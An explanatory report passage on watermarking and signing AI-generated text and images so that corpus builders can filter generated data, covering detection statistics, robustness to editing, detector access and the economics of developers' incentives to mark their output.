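A filter gives half the value of a perfect one when its miss rate e is h/(1 − h), because missed items are then as numerous as human ones. At h = 0.10 that rate is 0.11, so the filter must catch 89% of generated items. At h = 0.50 or above, a builder gets at least half the value without any marks. The required miss rate shrinks with h, and Kanabar and Gastpar prove the general version. A detector can multiply the value of an item by at most 1/e, however small h becomes. At e = 0.57 that limit is a factor of 1.8, whereas perfect marks at h = 0.01 would give a factor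 of 100.

Universal marking would not be enough at the bottom of the table. If every developer marked its output but survival and detection stayed at 80% and 90%, the filter would catch 72% of generated text. The value would rise to 0.69 at h = 0.75, more than nine-tenths of what perfect filtering would give, but only to 0.028 at h = 0.10, a little over a quarter.

The value of h also affects how the benefit grows as the filter catches more generated text. At h = 0.75, each additional tenth caught is worth about as much as the one before. At h = 0.10, catching the first 90% raises the value of the corpus from 0.010 to 0.053, and catching the last 10% raises it to 0.100. In the second case, a developer who starts marking when few others do would add almost nothing to the quality of anyone's corpus, which would weaken the incentive to mark.

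### When the filter removes human text

These figures assume that the filter never removes human writing. Human text won't carry a valid signature by accident, but some of it will match a watermark by chance. How often this happens depends on the threshold the detector's owner sets.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, give formulas for the size and the human share of what a filter leaves behind. Let f be the false alarm rate, the fraction of human items that the filter deletes. Putting their formulas into the rule of size times squared human share gives

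value = h²(1 − f)² / (h(1 − f) + (1 − h)e).

In the simplest example, a filter deletes half of the corpus at random. The human share does not change, but the corpus is half as large, so its value halves.

A filter that misses 57% of generated text can also do harm if it removes too much human text. At h = 0.75, a false alarm rate of 10% lowers the value to 0.558, just below the 0.563 of an unfiltered corpus. The break-even rate there is about 9%. It falls to about 2% at h = 0.95, because there is little generated text to remove and much human text to lose, and rises to 23% at h = 0.10. Keeping human text matters most early on, when generated text is still scarce, and catching a high share of generated text matters most later.

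Instead of deleting the flagged text, Kanabar and Gastpar's learner keeps both piles and weights each according to its share of human writing. In their model, this never does worse than ignoring the marks. In the example with 10% false alarms, 41% of the flagged pile is human writing. Keeping that pile at a low weight raises the total value from 0.558 to 0.588, which turns a small loss into a small gain.

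Experiments with real language models also suggest that deleting data can make models worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. Filtering helped small models and short training runs. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Given enough training, even adding documents with scrambled word order improved the larger models.

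That is weaker evidence about marks than it looks. The pages date from before 2023, so the experiment tested filters for language and quality, and almost none of the discarded text was generated. Mohri and colleagues also project that the full archive would overtake a filtered version only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, far beyond any training run so far. They note that false text which looks exactly like good text could still do damage. They did not find much of it in their sample, but a fluent generated page with mistakes is text of this kind.

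A builder also needs to estimate how much text to remove. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) scored text for statistical signs of generation, such as a narrower vocabulary, and deleted the highest-scoring parts before fine-tuning a model. They saw a risk of over-pruning when they deleted a larger share of the text than was actually generated. Their first method for setting a threshold also flagged clean text four times as often as they had intended. The tests were small, and the generated text had caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so they could not test whether removing it helps.

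### How far the formula carries over

Kanabar and Gastpar did not train a language model. Their items are independent draws from a fixed list. Words in a document depend on one another, and the number of possible documents is practically endless. They caution in the earlier paper that its results do not directly apply to practical settings, partly because the bounds need an effective sample comparable in size to the list. They conjecture that the dependence on h stays the same for more realistic problems.

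The proofs also determine the error only up to constant factors, and the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,500. The difference between 0.56 and 0.63 therefore describes only the paper's estimator, and another estimator might do better. The proofs do show that, for every estimator, marks that miss a fixed fraction of generated text fall further and further behind perfect marks as h goes to zero.

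The assumption that the learner knows h is harder to defend. In the example above, where people wrote a tenth of the batch, a learner using a twentieth instead would estimate the subject's share at 6% rather than 5%, and more data would not correct the error. Bakshi and Chakraborty say that estimating the real mixture is still difficult.

The learner also subtracts its own previous estimate, which it knows exactly. A company cannot subtract the output of its competitors' models in the same way, so unmarked text may be worth less to it than h². The mixture formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, from the previous section, describes a learner that subtracts nothing. Under that formula, catching 43% of generated text would cut the error that extra data cannot remove by 59% at h = 0.75 and by 14% at h = 0.10. Marks help this learner more, but the benefit still shrinks sharply as the human share falls.

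Filtering helps in all these calculations because the builder keeps old human data. Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse a learner that starts each round with a fresh batch and throws the old one away. By their formula, at h = 0.10 and with batches of constant size, its long-run error is about 5 times what an all-human batch of the same size would give. A perfect filter raises this to 10 times, because it leaves only a tenth of the batch and removes the generated items, which were the learner's only remaining record of earlier batches. This case is unlikely because real builders keep their archives, but it means that builders who delete generated text still need to store human text.

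Finally, these models treat each item as either human or generated. A page that a person researched and a language model polished contains new information but may also be marked as generated. A filter that deletes the page makes no detection error, but it removes that information from the training data.

### What cleaning cannot supply

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study whether a generator can still eventually learn to produce correct new text. They use a game from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) in which an adversary secretly picks a language, here an infinite set of valid strings, from a collection that the generator knows. Each round, the adversary reveals a valid string and the generator answers with a string. The generator wins if, from some round on, every answer is valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also reveal anything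 the generator has already produced, including its mistakes.

Replay often makes no difference. For some collections, a fixed number of examples is enough for the generator to win, whichever language the adversary picked. The generator can repeat the first example until it has seen that many, so none of its own mistakes can be replayed to it. The generator can also win eventually for any collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list. Racca and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case that sets aside every example matching one of its own past outputs, much as a corpus builder would discard marked text.

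The guarantee fails when the generator must commit to a whole language each round, which is closer to releasing a model that anyone can use. Four candidates are enough to break it:

- A contains zero, all negative whole numbers, and 1.
- B contains zero, all negative whole numbers, and 2.
- C contains zero, all positive whole numbers, and −1.
- D contains zero, all positive whole numbers, and −2.

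The adversary first reveals 0, which fits every candidate. Suppose the generator picks A. The adversary then reveals −1 and −2, both of which A could have produced, followed by every positive number. The answer must be C or D, but the generator cannot tell which, because it might have produced either negative number itself. Discarding both does not help, since the remaining numbers fit C and D equally well. Marking generated output would identify the answer if a person had written one of the two negative numbers, but not if the generator had produced both.

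A second failure concerns how soon the generator succeeds. In the standard game, for each language, some fixed number of different examples is enough. Suppose the language is either all positive numbers, or the numbers from 1 to some limit together with zero and all negative numbers. After the adversary reveals 1 to 50, the generator has seen enough examples that it must act as if the language is all positive numbers. It produces 51, which the adversary then reveals as an example, and the same happens with the next new number it produces. These examples seem to confirm the guess, but if the limit was 50, every number the generator produced was a mistake. Perfect marks would not restore the guarantee. They would identify the repeated numbers as generated, but the 50 genuine examples would still fit both possibilities, and only new human text could show which is correct.

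These failures require an adversary that chooses the worst possible examples, and Racca and colleagues point out that real data collection doesn't work that way. Their positive results also rely on generous assumptions. The only generated text in the game is an exact copy of the generator's own output, which the generator can recognise without a mark. On the web, people paraphrase and edit generated text, and most of it comes from other companies' models, so a builder would need marks to identify it.

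Their algorithm also uses a form of marking by omission. It never outputs certain strings that would distinguish one candidate language from another, so any such string that turns up later must be genuine. Kanabar and Gastpar propose a similar method, in which the learner occasionally publishes an estimate containing a single item, so anything else in the next batch must be human. Both methods make the output less varied. They also require that no other model produce what this one leaves out, and Kanabar and Gastpar concede that this may not hold in practice, where text from earlier models can still be in circulation.

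## Do marks survive on the web, and can a corpus builder read them?

The worked example above assumed that 80% of marks survive on the web and that a detector finds 90% of those. The real figures depend on the kind of mark, what people do to the content before a crawler collects it, and who may run the detector. Text is the hardest case because a copied paragraph keeps only its words, so a mark can survive copying only if it is in the words themselves.

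### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random. Several choices are often reasonable. For example, after "The weather was", the words "cold", "mild" and "awful" would all do. A text watermark relies on having more than one reasonable choice.

The best-known design is the red/green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before generating each word, the software combines the preceding words with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split looks random, but the same words and key always produce the same split. The software then slightly raises the probability of the green words. Red words remain possible, so the model can still write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" even when "Paris"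 is red.

A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It reconstructs the split at each position and counts the green words. Someone who writes without the key lands on green about half the time. If a text has T words and G of them are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2).

The score is the number of green words above the expected half, divided by the typical size of chance variation in that count. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) calculates it for two short passages about a turtle. The watermarked passage has 72 green words out of 100 and scores 4.4, while the other has 51 out of 91 and scores 1.15. Unmarked text passes the example's threshold of 4 by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

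Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If a watermark makes 70% of words green, a 200-word text has about 140 green words and scores 5.7. A 20-word text has about 14 and scores 1.8, and human writing would score at least that high by chance about 6% of the time. The 20-word text would need 19 green words to reach a threshold of 4. At 70% green the expected score is 0.4√T for a text of T words, so a text needs about 100 words to reach 4. A corpus builder can accept more false alarms than a school can, because it isn't accusing anyone. With a 1% false alarm rate the threshold falls to 2.33, and about 34 words are enough.

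The watermark also depends on the model having several plausible choices at each step. Code allows fewer choices than stories do, so generated code carries a weaker signal. The same should be true of quotations, addresses and standard legal wording.

Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidates for each word from the model's ordinary probabilities and picks one by knockout tournament, rather than raising the probability of green words. In Puccetti's example, eight candidates go through three rounds, each with its own key-dependent list, which cut the field to four, then two, then one. The detector scores every word against all the lists, which gives it more evidence per word than a single list would.

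*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and that Anthropic has adapted it for Claude. OpenAI has its own text watermark, textGrain. It is optional for companies that build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI is rolling it out to its coding agent, Codex, in the EU.

### Measured detection rates

The table shows how often detectors found watermarks in two sets of tests. The threshold allowed an average false alarm rate of 1%, except in the second row, where it allowed about one in 40,000.

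| Text tested | Watermarks | Share detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, unedited | 7 | 98% to 100% | Dao and colleagues |
| 1,000 tokens, unedited, strict threshold | 6 | 89% to 99.9% | Dao and colleagues |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 6 | 96% to 100% | Puccetti |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 6 | 83% to 96% | Puccetti |
| Half the words replaced with synonyms | 6 | 48% to 99.5% | Puccetti |

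The assumption of 90% detection therefore looks reasonable, even cautious, for a whole unedited article. Puccetti tested red/green designs on two fairly small open models, so those figures do not directly describe Gemini or Claude. The range in the last row is wide because the designs choose their green lists differently. The most robust design, Unigram, uses one fixed green list for every position, so replacing a word affects only that word. In most other designs, the lists depend on the preceding words, so one replacement also scrambles the lists for the words that follow.

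False alarms are a bigger problem for a corpus builder than these rates suggest. The 1% is an average over all the keys a company might pick, but the company uses one key for everything. Human texts share many common phrases, and if the key happens to make the words that usually follow them green, the detector will count too many green words in human writing in general. Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tested them on up to 10,000 passages from each of 12 collections. With the red/green watermark, as many as 15% of the keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked text.

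SynthID's main detector did much worse on Python code than on web pages. It combines the tournament scores in a way learned from examples, and no formula gives its false alarm rate, so the user must set the threshold on a sample of human text. Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages. The detector then worked well on other pages from the same collection, but on Python code all 1,000 keys had false alarm rates above 1.5%, and the average key flagged over a third of unmarked code. By the formula in the previous section, deleting a third of the human items from a corpus that is 75% human does more harm than good, even if the filter also catches every generated item.

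A corpus builder can partly remedy this by using its plentiful text from before 2022 to set separate thresholds for code, news or recipes, but those thresholds can go out of date. When Dao and colleagues set thresholds on one year of web text and tested them on later years, most of the detectors drifted, and SynthID's drifted fastest. The team tested the version of SynthID's detector that Google's researchers published, which may differ from the one Google runs. They rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report because OpenAI's detector is not public.

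Corpus builders can also test many pages together. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks are better suited to this than to judging single items, and compare it to testing wastewater to track a disease. Suppose editing has cut the green share on a website from 70% to 55%. A single 200-word page then has a z-score of about 1.4, too low to establish a watermark, but 50 such pages together score 10. Pooling also magnifies any bias in the key. If human writing happens to be 51% green under some key, 100,000 words of it score 6.3. The builder would therefore need to compare each site with old human text under the same key, not with an ideal 50%.

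### Signed records and image watermarks

With signed metadata, the program that creates a file computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It stores the hash in the file's record of origin and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. In the C2PA standard, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, this signed record is called the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard is meant to reveal tampering with the record and with certain parts of the file, but not with every part.

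Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should fail as soon as someone changes the document, whereas a watermark should remain detectable after moderate changes. Signatures avoid chance matches with human work, and a corpus builder can check them without needing a secret. But a file without a record could have come from anywhere.

Plain text has no place to store a record. Puccetti finds that signed metadata suits formats such as PDF, Word and HTML. Some developers are trying to hide the record in invisible characters between letters, but simple text processing removes them.

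Images have much more room for a watermark, because small changes to millions of pixel values are invisible. Some systems train one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished image and another to read it. Others add the pattern during generation, for example to the random noise that many image generators start from. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the red/green method to an image generator that writes images as sequences of bits. Its detector turns the finished image back into bits and counts green sequences, which make up about half of the sequences in an ordinary photograph. The researchers used bits because converting an image back recovered only about 2% of the generator's tokens, compared with 77% of the bits.

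The best image watermarks last well. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists a detection rate above 99% for Google's SynthID image watermark after common edits. OpenAI puts signed metadata and a SynthID watermark on the images its tools generate, and adds an inaudible SynthID watermark to audio.

### From the chat window to the crawl

When someone pastes a chatbot's article into a website, the text watermark is copied too, because it is in the wording. If the chatbot delivered the article as a PDF, any signed record stays in the PDF and doesn't reach the website.

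The site owner may then use only part of the text. If 200 words of a 1,000-word page are watermarked and a human wrote the rest, the page has about 140 + 400 = 540 green words and scores 2.5. The pasted part would score 5.7 on its own. A detector could find it by testing each paragraph separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Changing a small share of the words removes a much larger share of the evidence for the mark. SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens to choose their lists, so a word still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If someone changes 10% of the words at random, about 59% of the evidence remains. At 20%, only a third remains. With 20% of the words changed, a red/green watermark that worked this way would still score about 4 on a 1,000-word article, but only about 2 on a 200-word one. Real editing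 usually weakens the mark less because people tend to rewrite a few passages and leave others alone. Kirchenbauer's team found that even paraphrased text often keeps stretches of the original long enough for detection.

Anthropic's help article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation, which replaces every word, among the reasons a mark may disappear, along with heavy editing, paraphrasing and very short passages. A second AI system can also remove the first one's mark when it rewrites a text. This hardly matters for filtering if the second system adds its own mark, but a model that doesn't mark its output will turn marked text into unmarked text. People can also remove watermarks deliberately, and no current design withstands every determined attempt.

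Some text never receives a reliable mark. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not mark text reliably when the user changes settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Companies that build products such as website generators on these models can choose those settings.

After the crawler saves a page, the corpus builder can extract its main text, as was done for FineWeb. This preserves a watermark but would discard a signed record in the page's code. A builder who wants to use such records has to read them before extracting the text.

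Marks on images and video face different risks. OpenAI says in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that metadata can be lost when a file is uploaded, downloaded, resized, screenshotted or converted to another format. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also finds that some social media sites remove metadata during upload, and that a good watermark survives more kinds of processing than metadata does.

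Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether marks survive on social media. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files, 15 of which carried a standard machine-readable signal. They posted the files from empty accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, checked for automatic AI labels after 24 hours, and then downloaded the files again where they could.

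The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube, which received only videos, 5 of 8. The platforms labelled all the Gemini uploads. OpenAI's files carried signed metadata too, but TikTok and YouTube did not label them. An earlier test by the publication Indicator found lower rates, with YouTube labelling about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

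The downloaded copies had lost most of their original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. This fits the evidence that watermarks in an image outlast records attached to it. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files it served, and YouTube did so for some. The test was small, with one subject and one day of uploads, and it covered platforms that want to show labels to users. It provides little evidence about ordinary websites, where software often resizes and compresses every image.

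Platform labels could still help a corpus builder after the metadata is gone. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the labels on X and YouTube from the web page's code, and a crawler that saves that code could do the same. But platforms had labeled only 33% of the recent posts that trained annotators identified as deepfakes.

### Human writing that carries a mark

Some marked text is human work. Anthropic says that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise text, and that the result can carry a Claude mark even when someone else wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who drafts a release and asks Claude to tidy it up.

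Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, notes that the EU's AI Act does not require a mark on standard editing such as grammar correction. The watermark appears anyway because the software applies it whenever the model writes, whether it is correcting an essay or composing one.

The strength of the mark should vary by use, though. When a model returns someone's paragraph with two commas moved, nearly every word is the only sensible choice, so the watermark key can influence almost none of them. A light proofread should therefore leave a faint mark or none, while a translation or a free rewrite should leave a strong one. This is a prediction from how watermarks work, since Anthropic's warning covers all these uses but gives no rates.

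If it is right, a filter would remove few corrected emails but many translations. For example, a local reporter might write in Icelandic and publish an English version that Claude translated. The English text would have the same kind of watermark as an article that Claude invented, so a filter would delete the reporter's new facts. Yet the rewriting experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that human material in a model's wording can be good training data.

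Signed metadata could help here, because it can show whether a file is an original or an edited version. But copied text loses the metadata and keeps only the watermark, which is much simpler. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that could identify a person, organisation or chat. Puccetti describes more elaborate watermarks that encode a short message, which a developer could in principle use to label text as "translated" or "written". The software would first have to classify each request correctly, and a longer message requires a longer text. Puccetti knows of no method for distinguishing between improving an essay's style and writing the essay.

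Until such a method exists, a builder who finds a watermark cannot tell how much of the content came from a person. Giving marked pages less weight, as in Kanabar and Gastpar's method, would lose less than deleting them all.

### Who can run the detector

Anyone with the standard software can read a signed record, but reading a text watermark requires a key, which companies have good reasons to keep secret. Someone with the key could write offensive text that appears to come from the company's model, or check whether a marked text has changed enough to escape detection. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check, but Puccetti finds them less robust than those with secret keys.

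So a builder must ask the companies for access to their detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, universities and independent researchers, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI checks one file per request. It offers text checks only to organisations it approves case by case, including AI research and academic institutions. Puccetti found in August 2025 that Google had a waiting list for its text detector. Google has published code for SynthID-Text, but the code lets other developers build their own version with their own keys and does not reveal the mark in Gemini's output.

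These services suit an editor checking a suspicious article better than a builder filtering a corpus. If the average page had 1,000 tokens, the 36 trillion tokens left after FineWeb's first filters would amount to 36 billion pages. At 1,000 requests a second, checking them all for one company's watermark would take nearly 14 months. Sending the pages would also show a competitor what the builder was collecting. A university team building an open dataset might qualify for access, but a rival AI company has no obvious way into either Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme.

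For most text watermarks, including SynthID-Text and textGrain, the detector needs only the key and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Because it doesn't have to run the language model, a company that holds its own key can scan an enormous corpus with little compute. The difficulty is letting others do so.

Puccetti proposes a central verifier that developers could join voluntarily. It would check a submitted text for a signed record and, if it found none, forward the text to each member's detector. Each company would keep its own key. Users would not have to visit ten different websites, but the verifier would still handle one text at a time. For training data, it would be more practical for each developer to run its detector over a shared archive such as Common Crawl and publish a score for every page. That would also keep the keys secret, and nobody would have to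 send a private crawl to a competitor.

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that a detector should report its threshold, its expected false alarm rate, the kind of text its operators calibrated it on and the text lengths it supports, as well as "watermarked" or "not watermarked". Dao's results on code show why a builder would want this information. The EU's Code of Practice is moving slowly towards shared access. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that the Code requires interoperable detection by February 2027 but lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology becomes reliable enough.

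### A developer's own output

None of these barriers applies to a developer that wants to remove its own models' output from its next corpus. It has the key and can run the detector on its own computers. It can set the threshold for each type of text and change it when the detector starts to drift. It also knows which models it marked, and from what date.

Kerner and colleagues designed the BitMark watermark for this purpose. Only the model's owner can check for it, because detection depends on a part of the model that the owner keeps private. Kerner and colleagues consider a false alarm rate of up to about 1% acceptable for a training set with trillions of samples. The watermark is also "radioactive", meaning that an image generator trained on marked images produces images with a detectable trace of the mark, so the owner can recognise some images from generators trained on its output. Text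 watermarks can have this property too. Puccetti describes an experiment in which marking 5% of a language model's training data was enough for the mark to appear in the model's output.

A developer can find its models' text in a crawl without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything they write and searching for close matches. Puccetti judges this method more resistant to editing than watermarking. But it requires a huge database, and storing every conversation conflicts with users' right under EU law to have their data deleted. Sharing the database with competitors would make the privacy problem worse.

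A developer that filters out only its own models' output still leaves most generated text in its training data. Suppose its models write 30% of the generated text on the web, and its marks survive and are detectable at the rates in the worked example. The developer would then catch about 22% of all generated text. If half of the text is human-written, removing that 22% recovers about an eighth of the value that perfect marks would restore. The remaining 78% comes mostly from other companies' models, and to remove that text the developer needs those companies to mark their output and share a way to read the marks.

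## Why would a developer mark its output if others do not?

A developer that wants to filter out its competitors' text depends on them to take on the burden of marking it, and they depend on the developer in the same way. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of mutual dependence for decades, mostly among herders, fishers and farmers. How far their findings apply here depends on what kind of resource a web corpus is.

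### What unmarked text does to a shared corpus

Several writers call the web a commons. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) defines a commons as a resource that is hard to close off and rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Elinor Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* gives nearly the same definition. A fishery fits it, but a web corpus is not rival, because a company that downloads a Common Crawl snapshot leaves all of it for the next company. Crawling does use up server capacity, and *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that crawlers cause 65% of the most expensive traffic at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. But the damage to later models comes from what people add to the web rather than from crawling.

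Pollution is therefore the better comparison. Huang and Siddarth warned in March 2023 that generated text might pollute the datasets for future models. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, cite the writer Erik Hoel, who called AI pollution a tragedy of the commons. A company whose model adds unmarked text to the web slightly harms everyone who trains on it, but bears only its own share of that harm. Marking is less restrictive than most pollution control, though, because a developer only has to label its output, not reduce it.

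A mark that anyone can read is a public good, because one corpus builder's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and the developer cannot limit it to companies that helped pay for it. A watermark whose key the developer keeps secret is a private benefit, because only that developer can use it to filter data. Developers have very different reasons to provide the two kinds of mark.

### Five developers and one corpus

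Suppose five developers train on the same web data. A developer that marks its output loses 3 units of value, in lost users and whatever else it gives up. Its marking also makes the data worth 1 unit more to each of the five developers, including itself, for a total gain of 5.

| Number of other developers that mark | Result for a developer that marks | Result for a developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
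| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In every row, a developer gets 2 more by not marking. Even when the other four mark, it gets 4 by not marking and 2 by marking. If all five free-ride in this way, everyone gets 0, although everyone would get 2 if they all marked.

Four of the five could still do reasonably well without the fifth, since each gets 1 if all four mark. To protect the arrangement, they could agree to mark only as long as all four do. If one quit, the others would stop too, and it would lose its 1. But this works only if each member can see whether the others are still marking.

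The economist Mancur Olson described another solution in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the shared good to provide it alone. Suppose one of the five developers writes 60% of all generated text and trains the largest models, so that its own marks are worth 4 to it. It then comes out 1 ahead by marking its output, regardless of what the others do. The other four still gain only 1 each from marking, so they leave the job to it. Olson expected this uneven burden in such groups. At the survival and detection rates from the earlier worked example, the large developer's marks alone would recover 28% of what perfect marks would in a corpus that is half human-written.

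A developer may also have private reasons to remove its own text from its training data. In the owl experiment, traits passed between models only when both started from the same base model, so a developer's output may pose risks to its own next model that it does not pose to a competitor's. If avoiding those risks is worth 2.5 to the developer, on top of the shared benefit of 1, marking returns 3.5 and the developer marks. But it gets the same 3.5 if it keeps the detection key secret, which leaves the other four developers with nothing. Opening the detector would give those four a total of 4 but would only strengthen the developer's competitors, so the developer has a reason to mark its text but not to let others detect the marks.

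A developer would also choose to mark its output if the expected penalty for not marking (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) exceeded 2. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 20, and with a one-in-sixteen chance, it must exceed 32. A private benefit of 1 from marking would halve both thresholds.

The example treats every mark as equally valuable, but under the formula drawn from Kanabar and Gastpar's work, each additional developer's marking adds more than the one before. Suppose each developer writes a fifth of the generated text, marks are perfect, and universal marking is still worth 5 to each. If people write half of the corpus, the first developer to mark adds 0.6 for every developer and the last adds 1.7. If people write a tenth, the first adds 0.1 and the last adds 3.6.

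Since 3.6 is more than the cost of 3, a developer in that second corpus would choose to mark if it were sure that the other four did, but it would lose by marking first. So either universal marking or no marking could persist once established. The case for universal marking relies on perfect marks. If a builder could read only 72% of them, as in the worked example, the last developer's mark would add about 0.4, which is less than the cost.

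### What marking costs

Developers have published little about the costs that the 3 stands for. The most obvious is losing users. In *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that if one company adopts text watermarks, people who dislike them can switch to an unwatermarked rival or run an open model on their own computers. Some would have a fair complaint, since a non-native speaker who uses a model to polish her own prose may get the same label as someone who had the model write everything.

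Liu and colleagues do not estimate how much use a developer would lose by marking its output when others do not. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Saying so in a survey is easier than changing tools, so the real loss could be much smaller.

The survey's condition about a rival matters for the game because it makes the cost of marking depend on what others do. Suppose 0.5 of the cost comes from engineering and 2.5 from lost users, and the cost of lost users falls in proportion to how many of the four rivals mark. A developer that marks alone has a cost of 3. If all four rivals mark, its cost is 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gains. If one rival does not mark, the cost is about 1.1 and the developer no longer has a reason to mark. Open-weight models are a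 permanent unmarked alternative, at least for users willing to run them.

A second deterrent is the fear that marking will lower quality, a risk that depends on the watermark's design. The red/green method raises the probability of green words even when the best word is red. Suppose the correct next word is red and has a probability of 99.9%. If the software multiplies the odds of green words by seven, and half the wrong words are green, the chance of a wrong word rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Such errors are still rare, but they add up over a long answer.

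SynthID-Text's tournament avoids this. With eight candidates, the chance that a wrong word is among them is about 0.8%. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate wins one time in eight, so the chance of choosing a wrong word is still 0.1%. Google also tested the method on live users, comparing ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they found no loss of quality. Google was testing its own product, and few users rate answers, but the size of the test makes a large loss unlikely.

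Marking's effects on how a model behaves are harder to rule out. A company uses one key for everybody, so the model's word choices after a given phrase lean the same way for every user. Each answer can be as good as before while many answers to the same question become more alike. Errors also matter more when a model writes code or sends commands to other software, because one wrong word can break the result. A tournament design does little harm there, since it follows the model's own probabilities.

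Loss of quality is a weak argument against marking with the better designs, and the effect on users is plausible but poorly measured. If the true cost is well below 3, a modest benefit to the developer may offset it.

### Marking for private reasons

Liu and colleagues base their case for watermarking on its benefits to the developer. Writing in October 2025, when Google was the only company they knew of that had deployed a text watermark, they attribute the low adoption to four barriers: the risk of losing users, the difficulty of deciding who may run a detector, the ease of removing marks, and the unfairness of labelling people's own work as AI-generated. They argue that these barriers arise mostly from using watermarks to catch misuse, which serves the public but does little for the company that adds them.

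Proponents say that using watermarks to filter a company's own training data removes four obstacles to watermarking. Users need not notice the watermark, the detector can stay inside the company, and the mark can record which model wrote the text and when. Losing the mark through editing matters less, in their view, because edited text is better training data.

Two of these points are weaker than they look. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their text watermarks publicly, so users can find out about them and object. Editing also does not reliably correct a text's errors, since someone who rephrases a generated paragraph can remove the watermark but leave a false date in place.

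The paper describes another benefit of marking. If a competitor trains a model on a company's output without permission, some watermarks carry over into the new model, and the company can use them as evidence. A company with valuable models may therefore mark its output even if it has no interest in clean data. A company could also use its watermark to cheat on some public leaderboards, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. It could recognise its own answers and vote for them.

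Liu and colleagues see the most promise in a different technique, in-context watermarking. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, for example to prefer words that begin with certain letters. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the essay will contain unusually many of these words, which the teacher can count. The teacher wants the mark, the developer only has to build a model that follows instructions, and honest students notice nothing. These incentives align well, but the technique marks homework and peer reviews, not ordinary web pages.

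They also point to Apple's iTunes store, which kept the buyer's details inside each song file even after it dropped copy protection. Customers accepted this because they already preferred the store. In the game, a company loses less by marking if its users have strong reasons to stay, which again favours the largest developers.

The paper fairly presents the case for mandates, whose supporters compare watermarks to seat belts and argue that no single company has enough reason to act because the harm of unmarked content is spread widely. Liu and colleagues answer that good regulation takes time and varies between countries, and that one universal watermark gives evaders a single target. That last point is stronger for fraud than for training data, where few publishers try to evade detection.

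Developers that mark their output for private reasons could still produce shared benefits by exchanging detectors. A company can refuse to let others use its detector unless they offer theirs. If two developers already mark, they give up little by swapping detectors, and each gets a benefit of 1. A third then has reason to join them, and nobody has to go first at a loss. Economists call this a club good, one that members share and can deny to outsiders. The drawback is that it excludes those with no detector to trade, such as a university that builds an open corpus. Liu and colleagues warn that restricting access raises questions of fairness and competition law.

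### From Hardin's pasture to Ostrom's principles

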